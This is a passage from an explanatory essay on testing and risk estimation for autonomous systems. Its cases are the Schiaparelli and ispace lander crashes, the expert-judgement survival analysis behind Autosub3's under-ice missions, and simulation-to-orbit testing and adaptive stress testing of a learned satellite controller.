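| Sends no readings | Software loses track of orientation | Messages stop arriving | Switch to a spare sensor |
| Sticks at one value | Orientation error keeps growing | Accelerometers show different motion | Ignore it and estimate tilt by radar |
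| Drifts slowly | A 10-degree error changes the calculated altitude by about 1.5% | Compare with a Sun sensor before entry | Correct the orientation |
| Meets rotation beyond its range | Orientation error grows while the flag is on | Saturation flag | Stop adding up rotation, then re-estimate tilt by radar |

To complete the last row, an engineer would have to find out how long the flag stays on. Somebody working on Schiaparelli might then have measured it. But that row would be easy to leave out, because a saturated sensor isn't broken. FMEA covers only the failures that someone thinks to list, and an engineer listing ways for a sensor to break may not consider one that works correctly but meets unexpected conditions.

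FMEA also usually considers one failure at a time, whereas Schiaparelli crashed because several things happened together. The fast rotation would probably have been harmless if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, and the long flag would not have mattered if the sensor had never saturated. The rule that forced the software to use the radar readings was reasonable as long as the orientation was right.

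Hazard analysis is meant to remedy this by starting from unwanted outcomes and working back to the failure modes that could cause them. The York guide uses the example of a satellite that detects wildfires. One unwanted outcome is that firefighters respond too late to contain a fire, and another is that they go to a place where there is no fire.

One unwanted outcome for a lander is that its engines stop while it is still high above the ground. The software would stop them if it calculated too low an altitude, which could happen if the radar distance or the estimated tilt was wrong. The tilt estimate could be wrong even if every part was working. Systems-theoretic process analysis makes the search for such causes more systematic. Engineers take each command, such as "stop the engines", and ask what would happen if the software failed to give it, gave it at the wrong time, or continued it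 for too long or too short a time.

Engineers still have to imagine the causes, and anyone sure that the tilt estimate is reliable may stop looking too early. But a lander has fewer disastrous outcomes than possible faults, so a list of outcomes is more likely to be complete. Engineers can also add a safeguard that guards against an outcome directly, whatever its cause. For example, they could block the software from stopping the engines while the radar's raw distance reading is still several kilometres. This would have kept Schiaparelli's engines running, although the lander would also have needed a usable tilt estimate to land safely.

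### A crater rim on the new route

ispace's first lander reached the end of its planned descent on 26 April 2023. It was upright and sinking at less than one metre a second, as the engineers had intended. But when its software calculated that it had reached the surface, it was still about 5 km up. At that speed it would have needed well over an hour to reach the ground. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell.

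ispace (2023) traced the error to the moment when the lander crossed the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high. The ground dropped away, and the laser rangefinder correctly measured a much greater distance. A filter in the software compared this with the estimated altitude, classified the difference as a sensor fault, and blocked the rangefinder's readings from then on. The cliff accounts for only about 3 km of the error. ispace does not explain the rest, but without the rangefinder, the software had no way to correct any drift in its estimate.

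ispace's technology chief, Ryo Ujiie, explained in SpaceNews' *LRO image of ispace crash site* that the filter was meant to protect the lander from a faulty sensor. An FMEA of the rangefinder could easily lead to the same design, with "false reading" as the failure and "ignore the sensor" as the response. That response suits a broken rangefinder over flat ground, but over the crater rim it made the lander ignore the only instrument that was measuring its height correctly.

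The filter also resembles one of the checks Tolker-Nielsen recommends, which would reject an altitude change of several kilometres within a second. Schiaparelli needed such a check, yet a similar one led to the loss of ispace's lander. Engineers therefore have to test plausibility checks with surprising but true readings as well as false ones. They could also program a filter to accept a sensor again once its readings have been steady for some time. The designers of both landers had made the software treat the inertial estimate as correct when it disagreed with the distance sensor, but in both cases the distance sensor was right.

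The crater had not been on the original route. ispace completed the critical design review, the formal check of the detailed design, in February 2021 and moved the landing site afterwards. Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash, finds investigation* reports that the company thought Atlas crater would be a more interesting destination. ispace had run numerous landing simulations but later found that they had not adequately represented the terrain along the new route.

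The old simulations were still good evidence about a landing at the old site. For the new site, they could show that the engines and steering worked, but not that the altitude filter would accept the readings there. The Remote Agent's planner tests had similarly become less relevant when the project changed the flight scenario two months before the experiment's launch.

Schiaparelli's engineers had to predict how a parachute would behave in conditions they could not easily reproduce. The crater rim was much easier to foresee, because spacecraft in lunar orbit had already mapped it. Thousands of randomly varied simulations over the wrong terrain could not expose the problem, but a single simulated descent over the actual terrain, with the flight version of the filter, probably would have.

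A team can guard against this by recording the assumptions in each set of simulations, such as the route, the lander's mass and the sensor limits, and rerunning the affected tests when an assumption changes. Tolker-Nielsen found a related weakness at ESA, where the team had not kept its models consistent with the capsule as built. He recommended a plan for verifying every model and its parameters.

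### A different failure on the second attempt

After the 2023 crash, ispace said it would change the landing software and simulate a wider range of landing conditions. It kept the same model of lander without major modifications because most of the hardware had worked well on the way to the Moon.

The second lander, Resilience, tried to land on 6 June 2025. It was nearly upright in the last part of the descent, but usable rangefinder readings came late. *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder* (Sookdeo, 2025) reports that they began less than half a mile above the ground. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* reports that contact ended when the lander was 193 metres up and still moving at 42 metres a second. At that speed, it would have reached the ground in under five seconds. To stop in that distance, it would have needed thrust of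 nearly four times its weight on the Moon.

ispace (2025) found no fault in the guidance software, the engines or the power supply. It considered whether the rangefinder had pointed in the wrong direction, but found no error in its installation and no abnormal tilt during the descent. It concluded that the sensor had probably deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected.

ispace did not establish which, and the two possibilities call for different tests. If the rangefinder had been too weak from the start, engineers could have found this on the ground by testing it at realistic distances and speeds, on a surface that reflected light like the Moon's. If it deteriorated on the way, they would have needed to expose it to the vibration, vacuum, temperatures and radiation of the flight, then test it again.

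A simulated rangefinder performs as well as its programmers specify, so a better simulation of the terrain would not have revealed either problem. Engineers could have simulated readings that started late or never started, to find the lowest altitude at which the lander could still stop. An FMEA entry for late readings would prompt this test, but ispace has not said whether it ran it.

The first flight was also weak evidence that the second lander's rangefinder would work. The first lander's rangefinder worked at a height of more than 5 km in 2023, but that was a single success, and the second one may have differed from it or degraded more on the journey.

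### One failure per flight

A lander that fails in one phase of its descent provides no evidence about the later phases. Schiaparelli's engines did not carry out their planned 30 seconds of braking. ispace's 2023 lander ran out of fuel 5 km above the surface, so the company's 2025 attempt was its first test of the last few kilometres of a powered landing.

If a descent has five phases, each with an independent 80% chance of success, the lander has a 33% chance of landing safely. If the first flight fails in one phase and engineers repair that phase so it can never fail again, the chance rises only to 41%. A company that flew once every two years and repaired only the fault it had just seen could lose landers for a decade.

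Engineers can learn more from a failure by also looking for weaknesses that did not cause it. The Schiaparelli board believed that a shorter saturation flag alone would probably have saved the landing, but it still made 16 recommendations, covering the parachute model, fault handling, purchasing and the schedule. These mattered for the planned 2020 mission, which was to reuse the radar and much of the guidance design, with a parachute model based on the old one. Jan Woerner, then ESA's director general, said that without the saturation, the agency would probably not have found the other weak spots.

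ispace made a similar effort after its second crash. In March 2026, as ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026) describes, a task force examined how the wider system had contributed, including management, and not only the rangefinder. It used a method called causal analysis based on systems theory, which, like hazard analysis, looks beyond broken parts. The company presented the review as independent, although half of the twelve members worked for ispace, sat on its board, or worked for its American partner Draper.

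The task force's seven recommendations included choosing suppliers more carefully, assigning more resources to testing, and improving how the lander detects and recovers from faults. It also recommended terrain-relative navigation, in which a lander compares pictures of the ground with a map to find its position. ispace responded by combining its test and flight operations teams and planning a committee to assess technical risks independently of company strategy. These changes address more than the last failure, but the published summary doesn't identify which missing test would have exposed the weak rangefinder.

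ispace will try them on a different lander. マイナビニュース's *ispace、日米のランダーを「ULTRA」に統合 2027年打ち上げは延期に* (2026) reports that the company merged its American and Japanese designs into a new lander called ULTRA, after an engine under development failed to reach the required performance. The replacement engine has already flown on lunar landings. The next attempt moved from 2027 to 2028, and the American mission that had been due to fly first moved to 2030. In November 2026, according to sorae's *ispace、月着陸船「ULTRA」の基本設計審査を完了 エンジン変更を反映し次の開発段階へ* (2026), ULTRA passed its preliminary design review, which checks that the basic design is workable.

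The two earlier flights provide useful evidence about reaching lunar orbit, which ispace did both times. They are less informative about how ULTRA will land, because it is a larger vehicle with a different engine. The engine's record on other landers supports its reliability, but ispace still has to show that it works with ULTRA's fuel system, sensors and guidance software. The company has time to do this before 2028, and the design is early enough for test results to change it.

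## Autosub: estimating the chance of losing a submarine under ice

ESA and ispace could explain their crashes because the landers had transmitted data on the way down. An autonomous submarine that fails under an ice shelf may send nothing useful, and nobody can go and examine it. Britain's National Oceanography Centre lost its submarine Autosub2 this way in 2005. Before sending the next one, Autosub3, under an Antarctic glacier in 2009, the centre's engineers estimated the chance of losing it, and the director decided how large a chance the centre would accept.

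### No surface to return to

An ice shelf is the floating edge of a continental ice sheet, typically about 180 metres thick at its seaward end. Radio and satellite navigation don't work underwater, and sound carries data only over short distances. *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* (Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis, 2008) gives a maximum range of 500 metres for Autosub3's acoustic data link, but the submarine's missions would go tens of kilometres under the ice.

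In open water, a submarine in trouble can drop a weight and float up to where a ship can collect it. Under an ice shelf, floating up leaves it pressed against the ice. In *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, Griffiths and Trembanis (2007) thought a remotely operated vehicle might retrieve a submarine stranded within a few hundred metres of the shelf's edge. Farther in, they put the chance of recovery at almost zero, since a team would need to know the submarine's exact position and drill down with hot water, at great expense.

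The centre later lost Autosub3 in the Celtic Sea, where recovery was much easier than under ice. The National Oceanography Centre's *Loss and return of Autosub 3* recounts that searchers located it by its emergency beacon, and another ship picked it up from the seabed a few weeks later. Engineers found that a faulty navigation sensor had sent it in the wrong direction. It had hit the seabed and become tangled in a discarded fishing net. They repaired it within two months. If this had happened under an ice shelf, they would have lost the submarine and not learned why.

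### What the inquiry into Autosub2 could establish

Autosub2 had problems before its last expedition. According to the National Oceanography Centre's *Muddy Nose*, weaknesses in its commercial underwater connectors caused severe problems on an under-ice cruise in 2003, and engineers rebuilt much of the vehicle. On a trial after the rebuild, it ploughed into the seabed because of a faulty altimeter. So much mud collected in its nose that it couldn't surface even after dropping its weight.

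In February 2005, Autosub2 completed one mission under the Fimbul ice shelf in Antarctica. It disappeared on the second, on 16 February, beneath 250 metres of ice and about 15 km from the shelf's edge. Fazackerley (2005), in *'The ice pack may shut the door in our face'*, put the submarine's cost at £1.5 million and described total silence after the dive. The operators' account, the National Oceanography Centre's *Missing in Action*, adds that a beacon gave them its exact location, but they had no way to reach it.

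The centre set up a board of inquiry. *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) attributes the loss to a technical failure, but without the wreck the board could not determine which one. It considered an abort command and a loss of power equally likely explanations. The board thought the original fault most likely arose during manufacture or assembly (52%), followed by maintenance (25%), design (14%), operations (7%) and external causes (1%).

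A group of experts met and agreed on each of these percentages, so they are judgments rather than measurements. Griffiths and Trembanis warn that discussion can push such groups toward a more extreme view. Nobody can check the figures against the submarine, but they did give the engineers a starting point. The board recommended paying particular attention to electrical connectors and wiring. It also called the lack of any formal procedure for assessing technical risk a major management weakness.

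### Old faults in a new setting

The centre could not estimate Autosub3's risk by counting earlier losses. By 2007, only two autonomous submarines had attempted missions under an ice shelf, and both had disappeared, one on its first mission and Autosub2 on its second. Autosub3 had never been under a shelf, but there was a detailed log of everything that had gone wrong with it in open water.

*Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) lists 67 faults in 43 missions between July 2005 and June 2008. Eleven missions had none. The submarine travelled about 2,184 km, so it developed a fault roughly every 32 km. At that rate, a trip 30 km under the ice and back would produce about two faults. Mechanical problems caused 20 of the 67 faults, and software errors caused no more than a tenth. One mission ended early because of badly crimped wires,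 and on another a recovery float came loose and its line jammed the propeller.

Autosub3 had survived all of these faults, so the researchers needed to know which ones would have been fatal under ice. They asked outside experts to estimate the probability of losing the vehicle if a given fault occurred in open water, in coastal water, under sea ice, or under an ice shelf.

Griffiths and Trembanis showed the experts a worked example based on a fault in an earlier submarine, Autosub1. In 1999, seven hours into a mission in open water, a software bug left it circling in a small oval at its working depth. Searchers found it easily by its acoustic signal. In the example, the chance of loss from this fault was 0.1% in open water, 10% under sea ice, and 70% under an ice shelf. The last figure was below 100% only because a short mission might end before the bug appeared.

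In earlier studies, Griffiths had made such judgements alone. He worked closely with the Autosub team and used only two or three possible probabilities, such as 0, 25% and 100%. Critics found this too insular, although Trembanis considered his closeness to the team a strength. For the new study, ten experts from outside the centre, with 1.5 to 24 years of experience, judged the first 63 faults, and three of the centre's own staff judged the last four. Eight of the outside experts gave a probability directly. Three, including one of those eight, chose whether loss or survival was more likely and then gave its probability. The risk model used the eight direct sets of answers.

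Griffiths and Trembanis describe the problem as "trans-scientific", meaning that it can be stated in scientific terms but science alone can't solve it. Brito, Griffiths and Challenor similarly write in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (2010) that risk assessment for such systems depends on expert knowledge as much as on hard statistics.

### How far the experts disagreed

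The table gives each expert's average answer, as reported by Brito and Griffiths. The third column is the open-water average multiplied by 63, which is the number of losses the expert should have expected from the faults in the log.

| Expert | Average chance of loss, open water | Losses expected from 63 faults | Average chance of loss, ice shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 0.1 | 25% |
| B | 0.3% | 0.2 | 39% |
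| C | 0.3% | 0.2 | 7% |
| D | 1.1% | 0.7 | 36% |
| E | 1.6% | 1.0 | 7% |
| F | 2.2% | 1.4 | 20% |
| G | 4.5% | 2.8 | 34% |
| H | 7.2% | 4.5 | 37% |

All 63 faults had happened in open water without a loss. If expert H's answers were right and the faults were independent, the chance of no losses would be below 1%, so H was almost certainly too pessimistic about open water. The questionnaire included a similar check after the first group of faults, where experts were told to calculate the submarine's overall chance of survival and reconsider their answers if the result seemed unreasonable.

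No similar check existed for the ice shelf, where the highest average was more than five times the lowest. An expert's record in open water was a poor guide to their estimates under the shelf. Expert B gave one of the lowest averages for open water but the highest for the shelf.

Brito and colleagues (2008) read the experts' written reasons for their answers and found that they had sometimes imagined different situations. On one mission, the submarine had headed out of control. One expert put the chance of loss in open water at 80%, assuming that the tracking and emergency systems had also failed, while most of the others assumed they still worked. The same expert thought a runaway submarine would be safer near the coast, where someone might find it on a beach, while others worried about rocks and ships.

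Brito and colleagues also saw signs of anchoring, in which a person's first estimate pulls later ones towards it. Expert H wrote that a small depth oscillation should pose little risk but still gave it a high probability of loss in coastal water, apparently carried over from open water. Wording also seems to have affected some experts' answers. The propeller had jammed in the same way on two missions, but only one description mentioned how the crew had recovered the submarine. The researchers queried about a tenth of the combinations of fault and setting, and recommended that particular experts reconsider. Brito and Griffiths mention fifteen such recommendations but not whether anyone changed an answer.

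The researchers combined the answers using a linear opinion pool, which is a weighted average. Griffiths and Trembanis had asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 5 with each answer, so that uncertain answers would count for less. If one expert says 90% with a confidence of 4, and another says 20% with a confidence of 2, the combined probability is (4 × 90% + 2 × 20%) / 6, or about 67%.

Averaging all eight experts' answers would have hidden their disagreement, so the researchers built an optimistic model and a pessimistic one. For the ice shelf, only experts C and F were optimists. The researchers grouped experts by how their answers were distributed, not by their averages, so expert E counted as a pessimist despite an average of 7%.

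The optimists gave the jammed propeller a higher chance of causing a loss under the shelf than the pessimists did, 98% against 83%. The groups differed more, and in the opposite direction, on the wiring fault that had forced an abort, which the pessimists put at 84% and the optimists at 41% at most. The optimists' estimate is surprisingly low, because the inquiry had singled out wiring and identified an abort as a possible cause of Autosub2's loss.

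### From judgements to a survival curve

The researchers then adapted the Kaplan-Meier method to estimate the chance of completing a mission of a given length. Medical researchers use this method to estimate how long patients survive when some leave a study alive. At each distance where a loss occurred, the method calculates the share of missions still running that survived. It then multiplies the shares for all such distances up to the given length.

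Autosub3 had faults but no losses, so each fault counted as a fraction of a loss, equal to the experts' probability. If n missions had got as far as the fault, and the experts gave it a probability p of causing a loss, the chance of surviving that point is

1 − p/n.

Suppose a submarine has run four missions. Two ended as planned, after 10 km and 60 km, and the other two ended with faults, at 30 km and 90 km.

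| Distance | What happened | Missions that got this far | Experts' chance of loss | Chance of surviving this point | Chance of surviving so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | Mission A ended as planned | 4 | none | 100% | 100% |
| 30 km | Mission B had a fault | 3 | 60% | 1 − 0.6/3 = 80% | 80% |
| 60 km | Mission C ended as planned | 2 | none | 100% | 80% |
| 90 km | Mission D had a fault | 1 | 25% | 1 − 0.25/1 = 75% | 60% |

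The estimated chance of surviving a 70 km mission is 80%, and for three such missions it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. If the experts had considered both faults certain to be fatal, the chance of surviving 100 km would be zero. The experts thought mission D's fault was much less dangerous than mission B's, but it lowers the curve by as much because no other mission got that far. Estimates for long missions therefore depend heavily on a few faults.

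On the optimists' curve for Autosub3 under an ice shelf, the chance of survival fell by about 10 percentage points in the first 30 km but only another 2 points in the next 70 km. As a precaution, the submarine could therefore travel the first 30 km in open water, so that most of the dangerous faults would appear while a ship was nearby to recover it. Brito and Griffiths call this stretch a monitoring distance. If the submarine survived it, its chance of surviving the next 70 km under the ice would be 0.88/0.90, or about 98%.

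A Kaplan-Meier curve falls only where a fault happened, so it can make this precaution look too good. In the invented example, a submarine that survived 40 km in open water would seem to face no risk at all until 90 km. The researchers therefore fitted a smooth curve called a Weibull distribution:

chance of surviving r km = exp(−(r/a)^b),

where a sets the scale and b the shape. If b is below 1, the risk per kilometre falls as the mission goes on.

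A monitoring distance works best for catching faults that would appear early wherever the submarine was, such as a loose line or a leaking seal. It can't expose problems that only the ice would cause.

### A risk budget for Pine Island Glacier

The target in 2009 was Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica, where scientists wanted to know how warm deep water reached the underside of the ice and melted it. The centre's new procedure separated the decision about how much risk to take from the estimate of the risk. The director set an acceptable chance of loss for each plan, taking into account the cost of the submarine and its operations, how much it had already been used, and the owner's appetite for risk. Engineers then estimated the actual chance. If it was above the acceptable level, they had to reduce it or drop missions.

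Each plan in the table also included three missions outside the shelf. The estimates, made with the Kaplan-Meier method, range from the optimists' figure to the pessimists'.

| Plan | Acceptable chance of loss | Estimate before precautions | Monitoring distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three 60 km missions under the shelf, no sea ice | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km |
| The same, with sea ice in front of the shelf | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km |
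| Three 60 km and three 120 km missions under the shelf, no sea ice | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km |
| The same, with sea ice in front of the shelf | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km |

Every plan exceeded its limit by a wide margin, even on the optimists' figures. The engineers lowered the estimates by redesigning a faulty part and adding monitoring distances. With these precautions, Brito and colleagues (2008) report estimated risks of 10%, 17%, 20% and 23%, which exactly match the director's limits. The engineers chose the monitoring distances to meet those limits, so the match isn't evidence that the estimates were right. Brito and Griffiths do not state whether these distances met the limits under the pessimistic model as well as the optimistic one.

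The redesigned part was an actuator, a motor that moves the submarine's control surfaces. On mission 402, one had flooded and left the stern plane stuck. The optimists gave this fault an 89% chance of causing a loss under an ice shelf. Brito and Griffiths considered it fully understood and repaired, so they removed the judgements for mission 402 from the data. These included the optimists' 73% for an abort after a network failure. According to the log, that abort was only "possibly" a side effect of actuator or motor problems, so removing it relied on a generous assumption.

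Removing a repaired fault from the estimate also assumes that the repair created no new one. Mission 415 was the first to use a rudder actuator of a new design. The actuator overheated and its motor seized, and the submarine spent most of the mission circling at depth, the kind of setback Littlewood and Strigini had warned about. The researchers kept this fault in the estimate, and the optimists gave it a 41% chance of causing a loss under an ice shelf.

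The calculation also included ten fault-free 5 km missions that Autosub3 had not yet completed. In its last trials before Antarctica, in June 2008, the submarine had four faults in four missions. The centre's experts gave one of these faults a 67% chance of causing a loss under an ice shelf.

### A collision 55 km from open water

The expedition found no sea ice in front of the glacier in January 2009, so the team started the first plan, intending to continue with the longer missions. After a test dive, Autosub3 completed three missions, each going 30 km under the shelf and back.

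Mission 431 was supposed to travel 60 km under the ice shelf. At 55 km, the collision-avoidance system failed to stop the submarine from hitting the ice. The impact damaged its nose and some instruments, but it returned to the meeting point in open water. A fault log from open-water tests could not have included a collision with an ice shelf. The planners had also assumed a fairly flat seabed, but the mission revealed a ridge about 300 metres high.

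The scientists wanted two more missions to study the ridge. The engineers could replace the damaged parts, but the centre had already lost one submarine under a shelf, so the team updated the estimate at sea. Three of the centre's experts judged the new faults and, on average, estimated a 58% chance that a collision like this one would cause a loss. The team added this to the record and used the model to estimate a risk of about 5% for each further mission and 9% for the two together, assuming 100 km under the shelf and a monitoring distance of 48 km.

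These figures may be too low. Brito and Griffiths's published curve (a = 3,055 km and b = 0.57) gives 5% only if the 100 km includes the 48 km already travelled in open water. If the submarine instead travels 100 km under the ice after the monitored stretch, the curve gives about 8% for each mission and 15% for both. This is closer to what happened, since the next science mission covered 157 km, about 110 km of it under the shelf. The updated curve is also close to the optimists' original one, so the pessimists would presumably have put the risk even higher.

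The director approved the missions. After a 27 km test dive without faults, Autosub3 completed both and returned. By then it had travelled 510 km under the shelf in six missions.

This result supports the estimate less than it seems to. The campaign closely resembled the third plan in the table, for which the engineers had estimated an 80% chance of survival with precautions. Without the precautions, the optimists' figures gave 47% and the pessimists' 14%. A safe return was likely if the first figure was right, unsurprising if the second was, and would still happen about one time in seven if the third was. By the calculation for failure-free runs, six missions without a loss rule out only a risk above 39% per mission, at 95% confidence.

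### Objections to the method

Some critics thought a statistical estimate based on a single vehicle had little value. Griffiths and Trembanis replied that the complete fault history of one vehicle is worth analysing in its own right. Their argument is reasonable if the aim is to decide whether to send that vehicle on its next mission, and the centre did not need an estimate for submarines in general.

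To address expert bias, the researchers used a more formal process in which they trained the experts, asked for written reasons, and kept the optimistic and pessimistic answers separate. They also told the experts about earlier losses, because people may judge more accurately when they know how similar cases turned out. But two losses in two attempts under ice shelves is a record striking enough that it could have pushed the experts' estimates of the risk upwards. Griffiths and Trembanis acknowledge evidence that technical expertise does not make someone better at giving unbiased probabilities. A formal process can make bias easier to find, as it did with expert H, but the estimates could only be checked against outcomes, and there were almost none from under ice shelves.

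A fault log also omits faults that have not happened yet, but failure mode and effects analysis can include some of them. The centre later took a similar approach for another submarine, Autosub Long Range. The *Autosub Long Range risk assessment report* describes a November 2014 workshop where participants reviewed potential failure modes and ways to reduce the risks before a campaign in the North East Atlantic.

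Brito and Griffiths argue that a team can update the model when conditions change, as it did after the collision on mission 431. The team could do this because the submarine came back. If the collision had destroyed the submarine, the team would have learned that its estimate had left something out, but probably not what.

Repairs also leave part of the record out of date. The researchers therefore removed faults they believed they had fixed and added new ones, so the estimate depends partly on judgements about repairs. Brito and Dawson (2020) note that operators in extreme environments rely heavily on experts to judge whether a repair or precaution will work, but earlier research had not examined how reliable those judgements are.

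Other researchers have tried to include more than a list of faults. *Fuzzy System Dynamics Risk Analysis (FuSDRA) of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations* (2019) analyses Antarctic missions using system dynamics, which models how causes reinforce or weaken one another over time, and fuzzy logic, a way of calculating with vague judgements such as "fairly experienced". Chen (2023) reviews earlier risk models and proposes further methods for estimating mission risk and supporting safety decisions in harsh seas. Each cause added to a model needs data or another expert judgement.

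### The loss of Ran

In 2024, the University of Gothenburg lost its submarine Ran under an Antarctic ice shelf. Project leader Anna Wåhlin says in The Maritime Executive's *University of Gothenburg AUV Goes Missing Under Antarctic Ice Shelf* that this was the team's second visit to Thwaites Glacier with Ran. On the first visit, in 2019, her group became the first scientists to enter the area beneath the glacier.

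Ran's earlier return from the same glacier showed that it could survive such a mission, but didn't make the next one safe. An operator who accepts a 5% risk of loss on every mission has a better than even chance of losing the submarine within 14 missions, even if the 5% estimate is right. Neither a single loss nor a single safe return, such as Autosub3's, can therefore show whether the risk was judged correctly.

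## A learned controller taken from simulation to orbit

Autosub3's engineers could trace many of its faults to a particular part, such as a flooded actuator, and redesign that part. Engineers have much less to examine in a neural network, whose behaviour depends on thousands of numbers adjusted during training. Few of those numbers mean anything on their own, so the engineers have to rely heavily on behavioural tests.

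A 2026 study by Hobbs and colleagues describes a neural network that steered a small satellite. The team, led by The Aerospace Corporation, trained the network in simulation, tested it on increasingly realistic rigs on the ground, and then flew it. The ground results closely matched those from the flight, and the team concluded that ground tests can accurately predict behaviour in orbit.

### Pointing at a target but not at the Sun

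The satellite's sensor could not move on its own, so the whole satellite had to turn to aim it. The sensor had to point within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. These requirements could conflict, because the Sun's direction changed relative to the target during each orbit. No controller can meet both when the target is less than 15 degrees from the Sun, because even aiming 30 degrees to the far side of the target leaves the sensor pointing less than 45 degrees from the Sun.

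The network output a waypoint, meaning an orientation for the satellite to turn to. Other control software then turned the satellite using reaction wheels, spinning discs that rotate the satellite when they speed up or slow down.

The team trained the network by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. In each simulated run, the network received the satellite's state and produced a waypoint, the simulator calculated the result, and a formula scored it. A program then adjusted the network to raise its score. Training takes thousands to millions of runs, so the simulator must be simple enough to run quickly. After training, such a network normally stays fixed and gives the same output for the same input.

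### Why simulated training may not carry over

Training raises the network's score in the simulator, even where the simulator is wrong. If the simulated wheels respond instantly, for example, the network may learn to make rapid corrections that real wheels can't follow.

*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that directly commanded the reaction wheels of another satellite, the German InnoCube, starting on 30 October 2025. The real wheels behaved differently from the simulated ones. After being switched on, a wheel could take up to 20 seconds to respond to commands, and the three wheels did not all start together. Near zero speed, a wheel sometimes failed to respond for several seconds and then suddenly sped up. The speed readings could also jump by more than 150 revolutions a minute when the wheel's actual speed had not changed.

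The simulation included none of this, but the network still completed its turns. One reason may be that the team used domain randomisation, which varies the simulated conditions from run to run so that the network can't depend on exact values. They varied how strongly the satellite resisted turning by up to 15% on each axis, and made the sensor errors 20% larger than in laboratory measurements. They also allowed for errors of up to 25% in cancelling the satellite's own magnetism. That range was wide enough when they had to abandon a plan to use a second set of magnetic coils.

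The training did not cover the wheel delays. The network probably coped because it received an updated pointing error every second and could keep correcting it. A lander might hit the ground before it could recover from a 20-second delay.

Randomisation also covers only what engineers think to vary. Ono, Selva and colleagues (2026), in *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, note that the asteroid Bennu was unexpectedly rocky when the OSIRIS-REx spacecraft first photographed it. This made the planned laser navigation too risky for touchdown, so the team switched to an experimental camera-based method. A network trained only on smoother ground might have needed retraining and new tests after the spacecraft arrived.

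### What each stage could reveal

Like the Remote Agent's testers, the team made many cheap runs and only a few realistic ones.

| Stage | Real equipment | Problems it can reveal | Runs before flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | None | Poor decisions and rare combinations of conditions | Thousands |
| Detailed simulation | None | Wheels reaching their limits, unexpected interactions between subsystems | Not reported |
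| Processor in the loop | Flight processor | Late messages, mismatched formats, badly timed commands | 10 |
| Hardware in the loop | Flight processor, reaction wheels and a twin of the satellite's attitude control board | Differences between real and simulated hardware | 8 |
| Orbit | The whole satellite | Anything the models left out | |

In the processor tests, the network ran on the same type of processor as the spacecraft's and exchanged messages with a simulator on another computer. In the hardware tests, its commands also passed through the control board, which drove the wheels. But a computer still calculated the satellite's motion, and the team did not measure the force the wheels produced. If a wheel had produced less force than its readings suggested, the simulated satellite could have turned correctly when a real one would not have.

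The team skipped tests on robot arms or air bearings, mainly because the network did not have to interpret camera images or other sensing data. Skipping them would be a serious omission for a spacecraft that uses a camera to dock with another.

### Two problems found on the flight processor

The processor tests showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns, so the team reduced the frequency. The tests also revealed an error in the waypoint calculation, which the team corrected.

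Replaying recorded data would probably have missed the first problem. Suppose the satellite needs 60 seconds to settle after a turn, but the network sends a new waypoint every 20 seconds. In a replay, the satellite's recorded motion doesn't respond to the network's commands. The processor produces each waypoint on time and in the right format, so the test passes. In a closed-loop test, the second waypoint arrives while the simulated satellite is still settling from the first, and the pointing error grows.

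A replay could have exposed the waypoint error only if the testers had an independent calculation of the correct waypoints to compare with. In a closed-loop test, they could notice the error just by seeing the satellite point the wrong way.

Neither problem seems to have required a real flight processor to find. A detailed simulation with the flight version of the command software and realistic timing might have revealed them earlier and more cheaply. Hobbs and colleagues do not explain why the earlier simulations missed them. They report that developers quickly changed the network in response to tests, so the ten runs on the processor probably covered more than one version.

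### Searching for the most probable failure

Thousands of simple simulations can still miss a failure that requires several unlucky events in a row. The team also used adaptive stress testing, in which a program searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. The method treats the controller as a black box, so it works equally well for a neural network.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, start with a model that gives each disturbance a probability. If the disturbances at successive steps have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the probability of the whole sequence is

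p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

The search looks for the sequence with the highest product of step probabilities among those that end in failure. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of scores, so the method scores each step by the logarithm of its probability, because the sequence with the highest sum of logarithms also has the highest product. A run that ends in failure earns a large bonus. Any other run receives a penalty that depends on how close it came to failing, which helps the search build on near misses.

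Suppose a satellite's sensor must stay at least 45 degrees from the Sun and starts at 50, a margin of 5 degrees. At each step, there is a 1 in 10 chance of a small disturbance that turns it 2 degrees towards the Sun, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a large one that turns it 4 degrees. If neither happens, the controller regains 2 degrees of margin, up to the original 5. The satellite fails if the margin falls below zero within three steps.

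| Disturbances | Margin after each step | Sum of log-probabilities | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, small, none | 3°, 1°, 3° | −4.7 | 0.9%, but no failure |
| Small, small, small | 3°, 1°, −1° | −6.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Large, small | 1°, −1° | −9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Large, large | 1°, −3° | −13.8 | 1 in a million |

Three small disturbances are a thousand times more likely than the two large ones an engineer might test when looking for the worst case. The search could find the three small ones by starting from the near miss in the first row and changing its last step.

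Random sampling would draw each step according to its probability. About 0.14% of runs would fail, so a thousand random runs would have a 25% chance of finding no failure. This example has only 27 possible sequences, so a computer could check them all, but with 50 steps there would be about 7 × 10²³, too many to check.

Random sampling does have the advantage that it can estimate the overall failure rate, which adaptive stress testing can't.

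Its ranking also depends on the accuracy of the probabilities in the model. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent. On InnoCube, the same wheel failed to respond twice in a row, which suggests that one problem can make another more likely. If each small disturbance in the example raised the chance of another at the next step to 50%, the probability of three in a row would be 2.5%, or 25 times the original figure.

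### What stress testing has found

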